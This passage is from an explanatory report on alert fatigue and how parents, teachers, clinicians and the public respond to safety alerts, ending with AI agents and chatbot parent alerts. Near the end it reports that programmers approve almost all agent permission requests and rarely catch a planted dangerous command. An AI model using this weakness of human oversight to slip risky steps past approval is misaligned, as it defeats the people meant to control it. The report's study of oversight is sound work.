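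Parents who had never asked for the alerts still seem to have acted on them. Automatic enrolment raised students' average grades by about 0.05 points, from 1.89 on a four-point scale. It also cut failed courses by about 0.2 per student, from 2.4, or roughly one fewer failed course for every four or five students. With so few parents enrolled, the other routes produced no reliable improvement. Those groups were also too small to detect one, so the alerts may still have helped the parents who chose them.

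Opt-in enrolment also favours parents who already pay attention. All four parents who joined by the standard route had used the school's website before, compared with 40 percent of those who replied "START" and 31 percent of those enrolled automatically. Their children also seemed to have better grades, although that difference could have been due to chance. If safety alerts work the same way, a company that waits for parents to sign up will mostly reach families who already monitor their children.

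Bergman and colleagues surveyed 130 superintendents, principals and other school staff, who overestimated enrolment by roughly 40 percentage points for both routes that required parents to sign up, and underestimated automatic enrolment by 29 points. They expected about two in five parents to join by one of those sign-up routes, which attracted fewer than one in a hundred. Of the respondents whose districts already had such a system, 79 percent made parents opt in. A principal in such a district could easily conclude that parents don't want alerts, when most of them have never called the school for a password.

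Chatbot companies that require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts use something close to the standard enrolment route, which may help explain why so few families seem to have linked them.

### Consent and privacy

Automatic enrolment is not necessarily right for every alert system. In Washington, federal rules on student records allowed the schools to text academic information to numbers that parents had given them voluntarily. Parents could already look up the same grades and absences online, so automatic enrolment only changed how the information reached them. But an alert about a teenager's conversation with a chatbot gives a parent information they had no other way to see. The teenager's privacy is at stake, yet only the parent can stop the alerts by replying "STOP".

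Schools' contact records are also unreliable. In Washington, some parents who appeared to have mobile phones never got the first message, while others got it on numbers the researchers had taken for landlines. Sending a text about algebra to the wrong adult is embarrassing, but a text about self-harm might reach a relative the teenager is afraid of and may have been writing about.

On the other hand, requiring parents to opt in is also a decision on their behalf, since hardly any of them will. As a reasonable compromise, Heppen and colleagues told parents about the study by text and on paper during the first four to six weeks of school, then included everyone who had not objected. Parents of 9.4 percent of eligible students declined, so advance notice gave parents a real chance to refuse while keeping most of them in the study.

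For alerts from school accounts, a similar process seems defensible if the school also tells students what it monitors, asks parents to confirm their number, and lets students name an adult who should not be contacted. Companies that run chatbots have a harder problem because they often don't know who the parent is. They could require families to accept or decline alerts when a teenager opens an account. This would respect families' choice more than automatic enrolment and probably reach more of them than a setting they have to find in a menu, but the Washington trial did not test this option.

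### The size of the wording effects, and what nobody measured

Rewriting an official letter in plain language and explaining why a few absences matter has a real but very small effect. This is well established for one district and one kind of letter, although nobody knows which sentence caused the effect. Whether it is better to stress harm than benefits is unsettled. One large trial found that it was, another found no difference, and the summer-school trial could not separate the effect of bad news from that of useful news. Personal contact from staff has a larger effect, at least for children with a history of absence, but it changes who is speaking as well as what they say. Automatic enrolment matters far more than any of these. It reached more than eight times as many parents with alerts as enrolment by one-word reply did.

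None of the trials measured trust. The researchers counted absences, grades, course credits, replies and cancellations, which don't show whether parents believed the messages. Bergman and colleagues came closest. After the school year ended, they sent two texts asking a small number of parents whether they had filled in the next year's enrolment forms, to see whether months of alerts had made parents less likely to reply. About 20 percent of automatically enrolled parents replied, compared with 26 percent of parents assigned to the standard route. The difference could reflect fatigue or chance. Parents assigned to the simplified route replied at a similar rate (21 percent), though nine in ten of them had received no alerts.

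The other text asked whether parents would like a similar service the following year. About 16 percent of the automatically enrolled parents said yes, compared with 11 percent of the standard group. Receiving the alerts evidently didn't put parents off, and may have made them keener. But those alerts, like the ones in West Virginia, were probably accurate. No trial has tested whether kind, clear wording still works when a parent's last two alerts were false.

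To find out, a company could vary the wording of alerts it already sends, as the district did with its letters in the truancy trial, and ask parents a week later whether they would believe the next one. Detecting a change as small as 2 percent would take a great many alerts. With the detector in the earlier example, a service that monitored ten million teenagers would send about 113,000 a week, nearly as many as there were students in the truancy trial. Second alerts to the same family, which would show whether parents still trusted the alerts, would be much rarer.

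## Studies of teachers who receive alerts

A teacher can get a second alert in the same lesson, while a parent may wait years for one. Classroom software sends these alerts while the teacher is busy helping some students and supervising the rest of a class of about thirty. Most of the alerts are about learning, such as a student who is stuck or has stopped working. Others are about how students use AI, and a few are about danger. Unlike a parent who reads an email at work, a teacher can usually walk over and check on the student, who is only a few metres away.

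### Glasses that show who is stuck

Lumilo is a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose students are working with an AI tutor, a program that sets problems and responds to each student's mistakes. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes how teachers helped design it. The teacher sees icons above students' heads. A red question mark means a student seems unlikely to master a skill without help from a person. If a student seems to be misusing the tutor, the teacher may hear a soft sound that appears to come from that student's seat, according to *The TA Framework* (2020). Teachers had asked for a tool that let them keep watching the class, because they learn a lot from students' body language.

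Teachers can also select an icon to see which skills a student is struggling with and examples of the student's recent mistakes. They often used the examples to second-guess the software's diagnosis. In one pilot lesson, Lumilo flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher thought this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned about a breakup the weekend before.

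The main experiment involved 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight experienced maths teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions: the teacher wore no glasses, wore glasses that could display any student's screen from a distance but showed no icons, or wore the full version. Students practised linear equations with the tutor for two lessons, with a test before and after. The analysis covers the 286 students who attended throughout.

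Students learned most when their teacher had the full version. Those teachers spent much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test, and these students improved more than similar students in the other classes. Students with high scores did about equally well in every condition.

The glasses without icons also helped somewhat. The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning* reports that students worked harder and cheated the tutor less when they saw the teacher wearing glasses, whether or not the teacher was using them. Holstein said the researchers included this condition to avoid giving the icons too much credit. Schools that test safety software need a similar comparison, because students who know an adult may read their messages may write differently even if nobody acts on the alerts.

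Lumilo is good evidence that alerts can direct a busy adult's attention to the children who need it, but a false icon does very little harm. Teachers in the pilot lessons spent about 24 seconds on each visit to a student, so following an icon could be worthwhile even if most icons were wrong. By contrast, a needless conversation about self-harm takes longer and can upset the student. Two lessons are also too few for alert fatigue to develop.

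*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes a conversational tool that could succeed Lumilo and answer teachers' questions about their class. The tool might also ask teachers questions such as "Was Frank distracted in class?" to correct its estimate of a student. Its developers are building a prototype called Project Keating. Safety software could ask similar questions to identify false alerts, although each question would be another interruption.

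### Displaying, alerting and advising

In *Learning analytics to support teachers during synchronous CSCL*, van Leeuwen (2015) proposed that dashboards can reduce the information teachers have to manage, direct their attention and make them more confident in their judgement. Van Leeuwen and colleagues later tested how much help a dashboard should give. Trainee and newly qualified primary teachers looked at data from eight invented classes, each with five pairs of children working on fractions. They had to find the pair with a problem, or recognise that no pair had one.

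One dashboard displayed only data, such as how many attempts each pair had needed and how much they had talked. An alerting dashboard added an exclamation mark beside the pair with a problem. An advising dashboard had the exclamation mark and a short explanation of what might be wrong.

| Time per class | Dashboard | Correct answers out of 8 | Mental effort (1 to 9) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
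| Up to 7 minutes | Display only | 6.50 | 3.65 | 7.12 |
| | Alert | 6.82 | 3.65 | 7.15 |
| | Alert and advice | 7.11 | 3.07 | 7.55 |
| Up to 50 seconds | Display only | 6.65 | 4.52 | 6.74 |
| | Alert and advice | 7.50 | 2.77 | 7.94 |

Van Leeuwen and Rummel (2022), in *The function of teacher dashboards depends on the amount of time pressure*, conclude that advice helps when teachers have little time. The differences between dashboards were all statistically significant in the second experiment, with 35 teachers, but none were in the first, with 53. In interviews, teachers also said they would accept more automated help in a hectic lesson.

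Time pressure may matter less than that conclusion suggests. Teachers who saw only the data did as well with 50 seconds as other teachers had done with seven minutes, though they reported more effort. Teachers who received advice averaged 0.61 more correct answers than those who didn't in the first experiment, and 0.85 more in the second. The first experiment had fewer than 20 teachers per group, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

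The second experiment also had no group that received alerts without advice, so it can't show whether the exclamation mark or the explanation helped. Because every alert in both experiments was correct, the results show that teachers can save effort by following a dashboard that is always right, but not how they would treat one that had recently been wrong.

Researchers in Estonia made a similar comparison in real lessons, where 24 teachers supervised groups of students writing together. Teachers rated their workload at 35.6 out of 100 without a dashboard, 30.4 with a display, and 24.4 when they also received alerts and suggestions. But only four of the 12 teachers who got alerts and suggestions stepped in to help a group, compared with 14 of 19 who had the display alone and 11 of 24 who had no dashboard. Those differences could have been due to chance. Some teachers said they needed time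 to think about a suggestion and might use it in a later lesson.

Teachers can't put off a safety alert until a later lesson, so an alert that arrives during class should suggest something they can do without leaving the room, such as messaging the counsellor to collect the student.

### Labels about individual students

Some school software gives staff a label for a student that may last all year. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated how likely each middle-school student was to finish high school on time. Schools received the results twice a year, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defined a student as high risk if the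 score was below 78.5 even after adding its margin of error. The department also cautioned schools not to assume that a student with no score was safe.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 students and found that it ranked them well by risk. Nearly 97 percent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. A counsellor who took "high risk" to mean that a student would probably drop out would therefore have been wrong at least seven times in ten. The label was still informative, because high-risk students were about three times as likely as the average student not to graduate on time.

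To find out whether the high-risk label helped students, the researchers compared those just above and just below the cutoff between risk categories. These students are nearly alike, so if more of those labeled high-risk graduated, it would probably be because schools had given them extra help. The label may have raised their chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The result was just as uncertain among schools that actively used the system.

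This method could miss some benefits because staff could see the score as well as the label. A counsellor who relied on scores would treat students scoring 77 and 80 much the same, and if the system helped both equally, the comparison would find no effect. But randomised trials of other early-warning systems have also had modest results. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 schools across three Midwestern states, where the systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but did not measurably affect suspensions or low grades.

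Schools may not have known what to do with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. The state offered training and online advice, but García Mathewson writes in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (2023) that educators were not properly trained to understand the labels and intervene. Some students found the labels stigmatising.

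The scores also relied on the previous year's attendance, test results and suspensions. A counsellor who learned that a student had missed 15 days last year could no longer do anything about those absences. The West Virginia texts, by contrast, reported problems that parents could still act on.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest directing help to schools instead of individuals. In Wisconsin, choosing students for help using information about their schools and districts worked about as well as using individual scores, and five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn that this may not hold in places with different patterns of segregation. It may not hold for suicide risk either, since students in danger may be spread across many schools. But a district that already knows which schools have too few counsellors may do more good by hiring some than by buying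 software to label students.

Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that would better meet schools' current needs. The department's dashboard page still lists the data as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation.

Turnitin makes software that estimates how much of an essay an AI system wrote. To limit false accusations, by 2024 it was withholding estimates between 1 and 19 percent, where false positives are more common, and showing teachers an asterisk instead. This in effect raised its threshold, so fewer honest students should face questions, but a student who had a chatbot write one paragraph in ten may escape notice.

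Withholding the number also keeps teachers from misreading it. A score of 15 percent is an estimate of how much of the text came from AI, but a teacher could easily read it as a 15 percent chance that the student cheated. However, the teacher can see from the asterisk that the software found something, but has no evidence to check. A suspicious teacher may think worse of the student anyway. Showing a zero would avoid that, but it might lead teachers to assume that the student wrote every word.

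### Alerts about students' chatbot use

When a teacher gets an alert about a student's conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot may be at fault. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026), 27 middle-school teachers set up chatbots for their lessons and wrote a purpose and rules for each; one teacher, for example, wanted a fractions tutor that would give hints. The researchers then rated the chatbots' replies to the teachers' test messages. Only 19 of the 27 chatbots adequately followed their rules, and 16 adequately served their purpose.

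If a chatbot that was supposed to give hints gives a student a complete answer, the teacher needs to know whether the student asked for it or the chatbot gave it without being asked. An alert labeled only "possible misuse" may lead the teacher to blame the student for a badly written rule. The teachers wanted both summaries and details of students' chats, but the researchers did not send them any alerts, so the study can't show what they would act on.

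SchoolAI, a company that provides classroom chatbots, sends teachers alerts about self-harm and mental health, threats of violence, inappropriate content such as profanity, and unsuitable images. Its help page *Student Safety* tells teachers that a "Critical Alert" is a reason to look more closely at a conversation but "not a verdict". It explains that the system is cautious, so some alerts will be harmless "by design". It advises teachers to read the full conversation before acting and to use what they know about the student.

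Much of this advice fits the evidence. Lee and See's findings suggest that a teacher who expects some false alerts may forgive the first few. Teachers can also read the message that set off the alert, and in experiments by Manzey and colleagues, being able to check alarms kept most people from ignoring them.

The policy will probably work less well during a busy lesson, since some of those participants ignored nearly all the alarms once they had an extra task. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 students each send 20 messages in a 45-minute lesson and the software flags 1 percent of them. The teacher would get six alerts, and spending a minute on each would take up 13 percent of the lesson. A deliberately cautious system could easily produce that many. Teachers would probably check alerts carefully at the start of the school year and begin dismissing them after a glance within a couple of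 months.

Telling teachers that an alert is "not a verdict" can't prevent this, because the same hedge on every alert doesn't help them tell strong alerts from weak ones. The name "Critical Alert" makes the problem worse because it is used for both a swear word and a threat to kill someone. Teachers who have opened ten critical alerts about swearing may reasonably expect the eleventh to be about swearing too.

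SchoolAI's settings offer a partial remedy. By default, the teacher who started the session gets an email for every alert, and administrators can add other recipients for each category. A school could copy alerts about self-harm and violence to a counsellor who isn't teaching. It should also name one person who must respond, since several recipients may each assume that another will. Some schools can restrict one of the chatbots to hours when staff are available to monitor alerts, which is sensible because extra alerts don't protect anyone if no one is reading them when they arrive.

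Alerts about profanity could also wait in a list until the end of the lesson, while alerts about danger interrupt the teacher immediately. This would reduce interruptions without making the detector less sensitive. The software would still have to sort alerts correctly, because a suicidal message full of swearing might be treated as profanity and held until the lesson ends.

### Following teachers through a school year

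None of these studies followed teachers' responses to safety alerts over a school year. A company such as SchoolAI could run a trial with its existing software, randomly assigning schools so that teachers receive either every alert immediately or minor ones only at the end of the lesson. Its alerts have "View" and "Dismiss" buttons, so the company could record how quickly teachers opened alerts about danger in September and again in May. Such alerts are rare in any one school, so the trial would need many schools.

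Researchers could not tell from clicks alone whether teachers were considering the alerts, because a teacher who dismisses one in three seconds may have recognised a harmless joke or may have stopped reading alerts. Counsellors who didn't know how the teacher had responded would need to review a sample of students' conversations and judge which students needed help. The sample should include conversations that triggered no alert, since teachers who trust the software may have stopped looking for the students it misses.

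## Long-term records from hospitals, homes and public warnings

Schools have no long record of how staff respond to safety alerts, but hospital researchers have studied doctors' responses to prescribing alerts for about twenty years. Parents of children with diabetes have lived with glucose alarms for almost as long, and Americans have lived with tornado warnings for decades. These people faced real dangers and could stop paying attention. But nobody assigned their alarms at random, so differences in how groups respond may have other causes.

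### Doctors who dismiss nine alerts in ten

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, hospital software can display an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, meaning dismiss it and carry on. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counts 7,098 such alerts in one hospital, where staff overrode 92 percent of them. It also lists earlier results, with override rates of 58 to 95 percent in three early studies and 91 to 96 percent in three recent ones.

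Overriding an alert is often the right decision, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors have stopped reading the alerts.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians override alerts. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts.

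The researchers compared overload with habituation. Overloaded clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts, while habituated ones should accept a new alert less often as the months passed. The table shows the share of reminders that clinicians accepted, split at the middle of each measure:

| Measure | Clinicians below the middle | Clinicians above the middle |
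|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |

After adjusting for other differences between clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders was 30 percent lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The clinicians' workload made no detectable difference to acceptance.

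Ancker and colleagues found little sign that new reminders wore off. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one had responses that peaked early and then declined. It was about flu vaccination for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy by late in the season. But another study, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

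The finding about workload is weaker than it looks because yearly totals of patients and visits don't show how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so the finding is little reassurance about how a teacher busy with thirty students would respond to an alert.

The finding about repeats may also partly reflect reverse causation. A reminder that a clinician ignores in March will presumably return in June, so clinicians who ignore more reminders would get more repeats. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. Some clinicians may dislike a particular reminder and dismiss it every time it appears.

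Even so, repeated alerts are an obvious problem to fix in schools. A reviewer who has already read a student's short story about a murder shouldn't get a new alert each time the student edits it. But the software shouldn't delete all repeats, because a student who writes about dying on five different days is more worrying than one who does it once. It could group a student's alerts into one case and show the reviewer what is new since the last review.

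### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If too many useless alerts are the problem, removing them should help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of which were later judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. This cut alerts by 75 percent, and clinicians accepted more of those that remained.

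The acceptance rate for alerts can rise without anyone behaving differently. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after it removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and overridden 930. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is exactly 86 percent, and accept the same 70 as before. The change would be worth making because it would save them 500 interruptions, but they would not be paying more attention to the remaining alerts.

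A school that cuts back on alerts should therefore measure how many students in danger its staff reach, and how fast, before and after the change.

Some hospital alerts keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about a common group of painkillers, shown only for patients whose genes affect how fast they break the drugs down. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts overall, or 63 percent. The acceptance rate was 60 percent in both 2020 and 2024, although the yearly number of alerts had risen from 232 to 612.

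Prescribers accepted only 40 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 96 percent, calculated from the study's figures, when the patient had not. They were apparently most willing to accept an alert when it added information that was not in the patient's history. The study did not compare these alerts with broader ones, so the narrow targeting may not be what kept acceptance steady.

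Hospitals also send some alerts to the wrong person or for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses find patients with suicidal thoughts. It went off when a patient's problem list included an old diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient was in hospital, and it didn't give the nurse any action to take. School software could easily send a similar alert about a student who once saw a counsellor.

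### Parents who live with glucose alarms

Parents of children with type 1 diabetes have to give insulin, and too much can make a child's glucose fall dangerously low during the night. Many of these children wear a sensor that measures glucose continuously and sounds an alarm when it is too low or too high. Their parents are the closest long-term parallel to parents who receive alerts about a child's safety. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, reviewed 30 studies of these families.

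Nobody knows how many alarms the average family gets. Giza and colleagues report only that users may check glucose 15 to 48 times a day, with the youngest children near the top of that range. Researchers also don't know how a family's settings affect the number of alarms, or whether more alarms make people respond less.

The effect on sleep is better documented. In one survey, 73 percent of parents and other caregivers said that diabetes technology woke them, and more than half of those woke at least four times a week. In another, about 70 percent rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad. Without a sensor, many of these parents would have got up to check the child anyway, and the surveys don't show how well they would have slept. Some studies in the review found that parents slept better with the technology because they worried less.

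Parents also miss alarms. About a quarter of caregivers in an anonymous survey admitted that they didn't respond when alarms went off repeatedly, and one study found that parents woke to only 37 percent of night alarms. Better accuracy alone wouldn't wake those parents, because they didn't sleep through the alarms out of distrust. A company that sends urgent alerts at night would need a sound that overrides the phone's night setting and a second adult to contact if nobody answers.

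Many glucose alarms are false. A child who rolls onto the sensor can set off a low-glucose alarm by squeezing the fluid around it. In a 2004 study, half of the low-glucose alarms at night were false, yet 74 percent of users found the device helpful. Modern sensors are more accurate, but the result suggests that families will put up with many false alarms if the danger is real and they can check quickly. A parent who hears a glucose alarm can test the child's blood and give sugar within minutes, but has no check or remedy as simple for an alert about self-harm.

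Some parents responded to poor alarms by relying on them less. In one interview study, several caregivers set alarm clocks to check the child's glucose themselves, although the sensor was supposed to do that for them. This kept their children safe, but the caregivers lost sleep that the alarms should have saved. Other families, upset by an alert, gave the child too much sugar, and the child's glucose then rose sharply.

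Families can change most of the settings, and each change has a price:

| What families change | What they gain | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the low-glucose alarm to a lower level | Fewer early or false alarms | Less time to treat the child |
| Turn off the high-glucose alarm | Fewer interruptions | High glucose may last longer before anyone notices |
| Leave only the low-glucose alarm on at night | More sleep | No warning of high glucose until morning |
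| Turn alarms off at school | Less embarrassment for the child | Adults at school may miss a low |

In their review, Giza and colleagues report that an alarm set at about 70 milligrams per decilitre, the usual boundary for low glucose, reduces the time children spend below it by more than half in most cases. In one study, 47 children and teenagers had fewer episodes of low glucose each week during two weeks with optional alarms, but there was no comparison group. Giza and colleagues do not count the dangerous lows that families missed because they had turned an alarm down or off.

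Doctors disagree about the best setting. Some tell families to set the low-glucose alarm at a higher level so that it catches more episodes, while others recommend extreme settings that produce few nuisance alarms. Giza and colleagues advise new users to start with few alarms and tighten the limits as the child's glucose improves, because families ignore alarms that go off too often. They also describe a way to reduce alarms without moving the limits, which is to require three readings in a row outside the range. In simulations, alarms for a stricter glucose range went off 22 to 41 percent more often than ordinary ones, and this requirement reduced the increase.

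Schools could copy the gradual start by sending a new reviewer only the strongest alerts at first, then adding weaker ones once the reviewer has learned to handle those. Waiting for several signs would also suit some child-safety alerts, such as those about disordered eating, where a day's delay rarely matters. Waiting would be reckless if a message described a suicide plan for tonight.

*Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology* reports that some children turned the alarms off at school because they found them disruptive, and that in one study parents said their children felt nagged. These alarms were about the children's own bodies and nobody was accusing them of anything, so teenagers will probably resent alerts about their private conversations even more.

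All of these surveys struggle to account for families who stop using the technology. The share that stopped ranged from 12 to 62 percent across the studies that reported it, and in one study half of the former users blamed too many alarms. Surveys of current users leave those families out, so they make the alarms look easier to live with than they are. The studies also span more than twenty years of changing devices, and many are small, which may be why estimates of alarm fatigue range from none to more than half of users.

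### Tornado warnings that are usually wrong

Tornado warnings come roughly as often as parent alerts, so the two can be compared. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) covers counties in the southeastern United States where forecasters issued about 12.6 warnings per county in five years, or two or three a year. On average, about 87 percent were false alarms. By coincidence, this is almost the same rate as in the earlier example, where 88 percent of the detector's alerts were false.

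The economists Simmons and Sutter found the most worrying evidence that such warnings lose their effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, even after they allowed for how common and strong the tornadoes were and how early the warnings came.

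Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. For example, storms there may be harder to see, which could both lead forecasters to raise more false alarms and make it harder for residents to see a tornado coming. Older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had mostly found no cry-wolf effect, but much of it relied on what people said they would do.

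In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. They distinguished the actual false-alarm rate, which is the share of a county's warnings for which no tornado occurred in the warned place and time, from the perceived rate, which is what residents believe that share to be. The actual rate did not predict the perceived rate, but people in counties with higher actual rates were less likely to take shelter.

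Lim and colleagues found no link between actual and perceived false-alarm rates for tornado warnings in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in 2016. Respondents put the rate at 39 percent on average, less than half the true figure. The actual rate didn't predict whether they reported taking action during a past tornado, but those who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to report it. The odds rose by about 1 percent for each extra percentage point in the perceived rate.

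That last result probably doesn't mean that false alarms make people careful. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also be quicker to take shelter. The question may also have confused people. Respondents were asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 0 to 100, and they could have answered by thinking about how often false alarms happened in a year. Those who gave high figures did not rate the warnings as less accurate, which suggests that many of them weren't thinking about a percentage.

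These surveys also leave out people who ignored a warning and died, for whom ignoring it mattered most. Casualty figures include them but don't show what they did. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect from tornadoes is therefore real but mixed, and it agrees with the weak effect that students showed in the laboratory game about icy roads. An effect too small to show up in a survey could still lead to deaths if it made a few people in every hundred stay upstairs.

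People may not know the actual false alarm rate because the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, doesn't announce that a warning was false. Residents also define false alarms in their own ways. If a tornado touches down in the next county, forecasters count the warning as a false alarm, but a resident who sees the wreckage may think it was excellent. Parents may judge alerts in the same way. If an alert about suicide leads a father to discover that his son is being bullied, the company may record a false alarm even though the father is grateful for the alert.

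Parents may respond less to alerts after getting false ones, even if they can't say how often the alerts are wrong, so a company would learn little by asking them for an estimate.

Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44 percent said it would make them more critical. A false tornado alarm usually means that a family spends half an hour in the basement, and no one in the family is suspected of anything. After a false alert about self-harm, the parent may feel relieved while the child is furious at having been suspected.

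In 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had raised the threshold for issuing a warning. As usually happens with a higher threshold, they sent fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. They also gave people less time to respond. Simmons defended the change, citing the link between false alarms and deaths.

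### Switching off emergency alerts on phones

Emergency alerts on American phones come with a loud tone and a vibration. Owners can switch off most kinds, including AMBER alerts about abducted children, but not national alerts. The *Seventh Report and Order and Eleventh Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), from the US communications regulator, the FCC, gives the results of a survey of 80,161 people by the research organisation RAND after a nationwide test in October 2023. About 17.5 percent of adults with working phones said they had switched off at least one kind of alert, most often AMBER alerts.

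That is far more than the 2 percent or fewer of West Virginia parents who cancelled texts about their own child's schoolwork. An AMBER alert is usually about someone else's child, and it may wake a person at night over a search on the other side of a large state. People switched off alerts at the highest rates in states that had often sent AMBER alerts to everyone. The rate was 29.5 percent in Texas and under 5 percent in six states, according to the French magazine Risques Infos.

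The pattern suggests that people switch off alerts they can't use. A school district that copies every alert to every principal would be making the same mistake as a state that wakes its whole population. But states differ in many other ways, and people answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether they switched alerts off after receiving some or on the day they bought their phones.

In *Do Alerts Really Work*, an episode of the podcast The Alerting Authority, the RAND researcher Steratore said that people with subsidised phones were almost three times as likely to have switched off alerts, and that younger adults were more likely to have done so than older ones. Steratore stressed that these are correlations and that researchers still need to find out why they occur. If the same holds for parents, alerts would fail most often in poorer families, who may also have the least access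 to a counsellor or a doctor.

The FCC responded by letting authorities send silent alerts, without the tone, the vibration or both. It refused to let phone owners permanently mute all alerts, because they might then miss a warning that needs action within minutes. In July 2026, the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) asked for comments on further changes to make the alerts more flexible. Designers of parent alerts could similarly use a loud sound for a child in immediate danger and a quiet message for everything else.

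Sutton (2025) points out that emergency managers often blame fatigue when people switch off alerts, though researchers have done little to define the term. Someone who switches off AMBER alerts but keeps tornado warnings has chosen which alerts are worth the interruption, as a sensible parent would with a school app, and may not be tired of alerts in general.

### Programmers who approve almost everything

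A newer record comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's computer and ask permission before risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of these requests, but reject 39 percent of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

Most of these users are programmers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Parents and teachers have no such training, so they might approve even more, or they might refuse out of caution. The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine steps. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so rejections are a poor measure of how well they look for danger.

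Anthropic ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Software that checked the same commands blocked 89 percent of them.

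The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the figures to support a product change that now lets the software approve most steps. Still, long exposure during the test can't explain the low rate at the start of a session. Many testers seem to have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve".

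According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had also at some point turned off the checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes a similar response in some hospitals, where staff deliberately disabled alarms on patients' wearable monitors because earlier alarms had exhausted the nurses.

Schools could use the planted command method. A district could tell its reviewers that it will occasionally add a realistic but invented alert to their queue, then count how many they catch in September and in May. The invented alerts would have to be rare, and the software would have to identify each one as invented before anybody contacted a family.

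## Tests of parent alerts in chatbots and social apps

In 2026, Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents when teenagers write about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Its testers opened accounts for invented teenagers, linked the accounts to parents, and typed messages about these subjects. Hardly any alerts reached the parents. OpenAI disputes the findings, and much of the argument depends on how families sign up for alerts and what triggers them.

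### Who gets an alert, and about what

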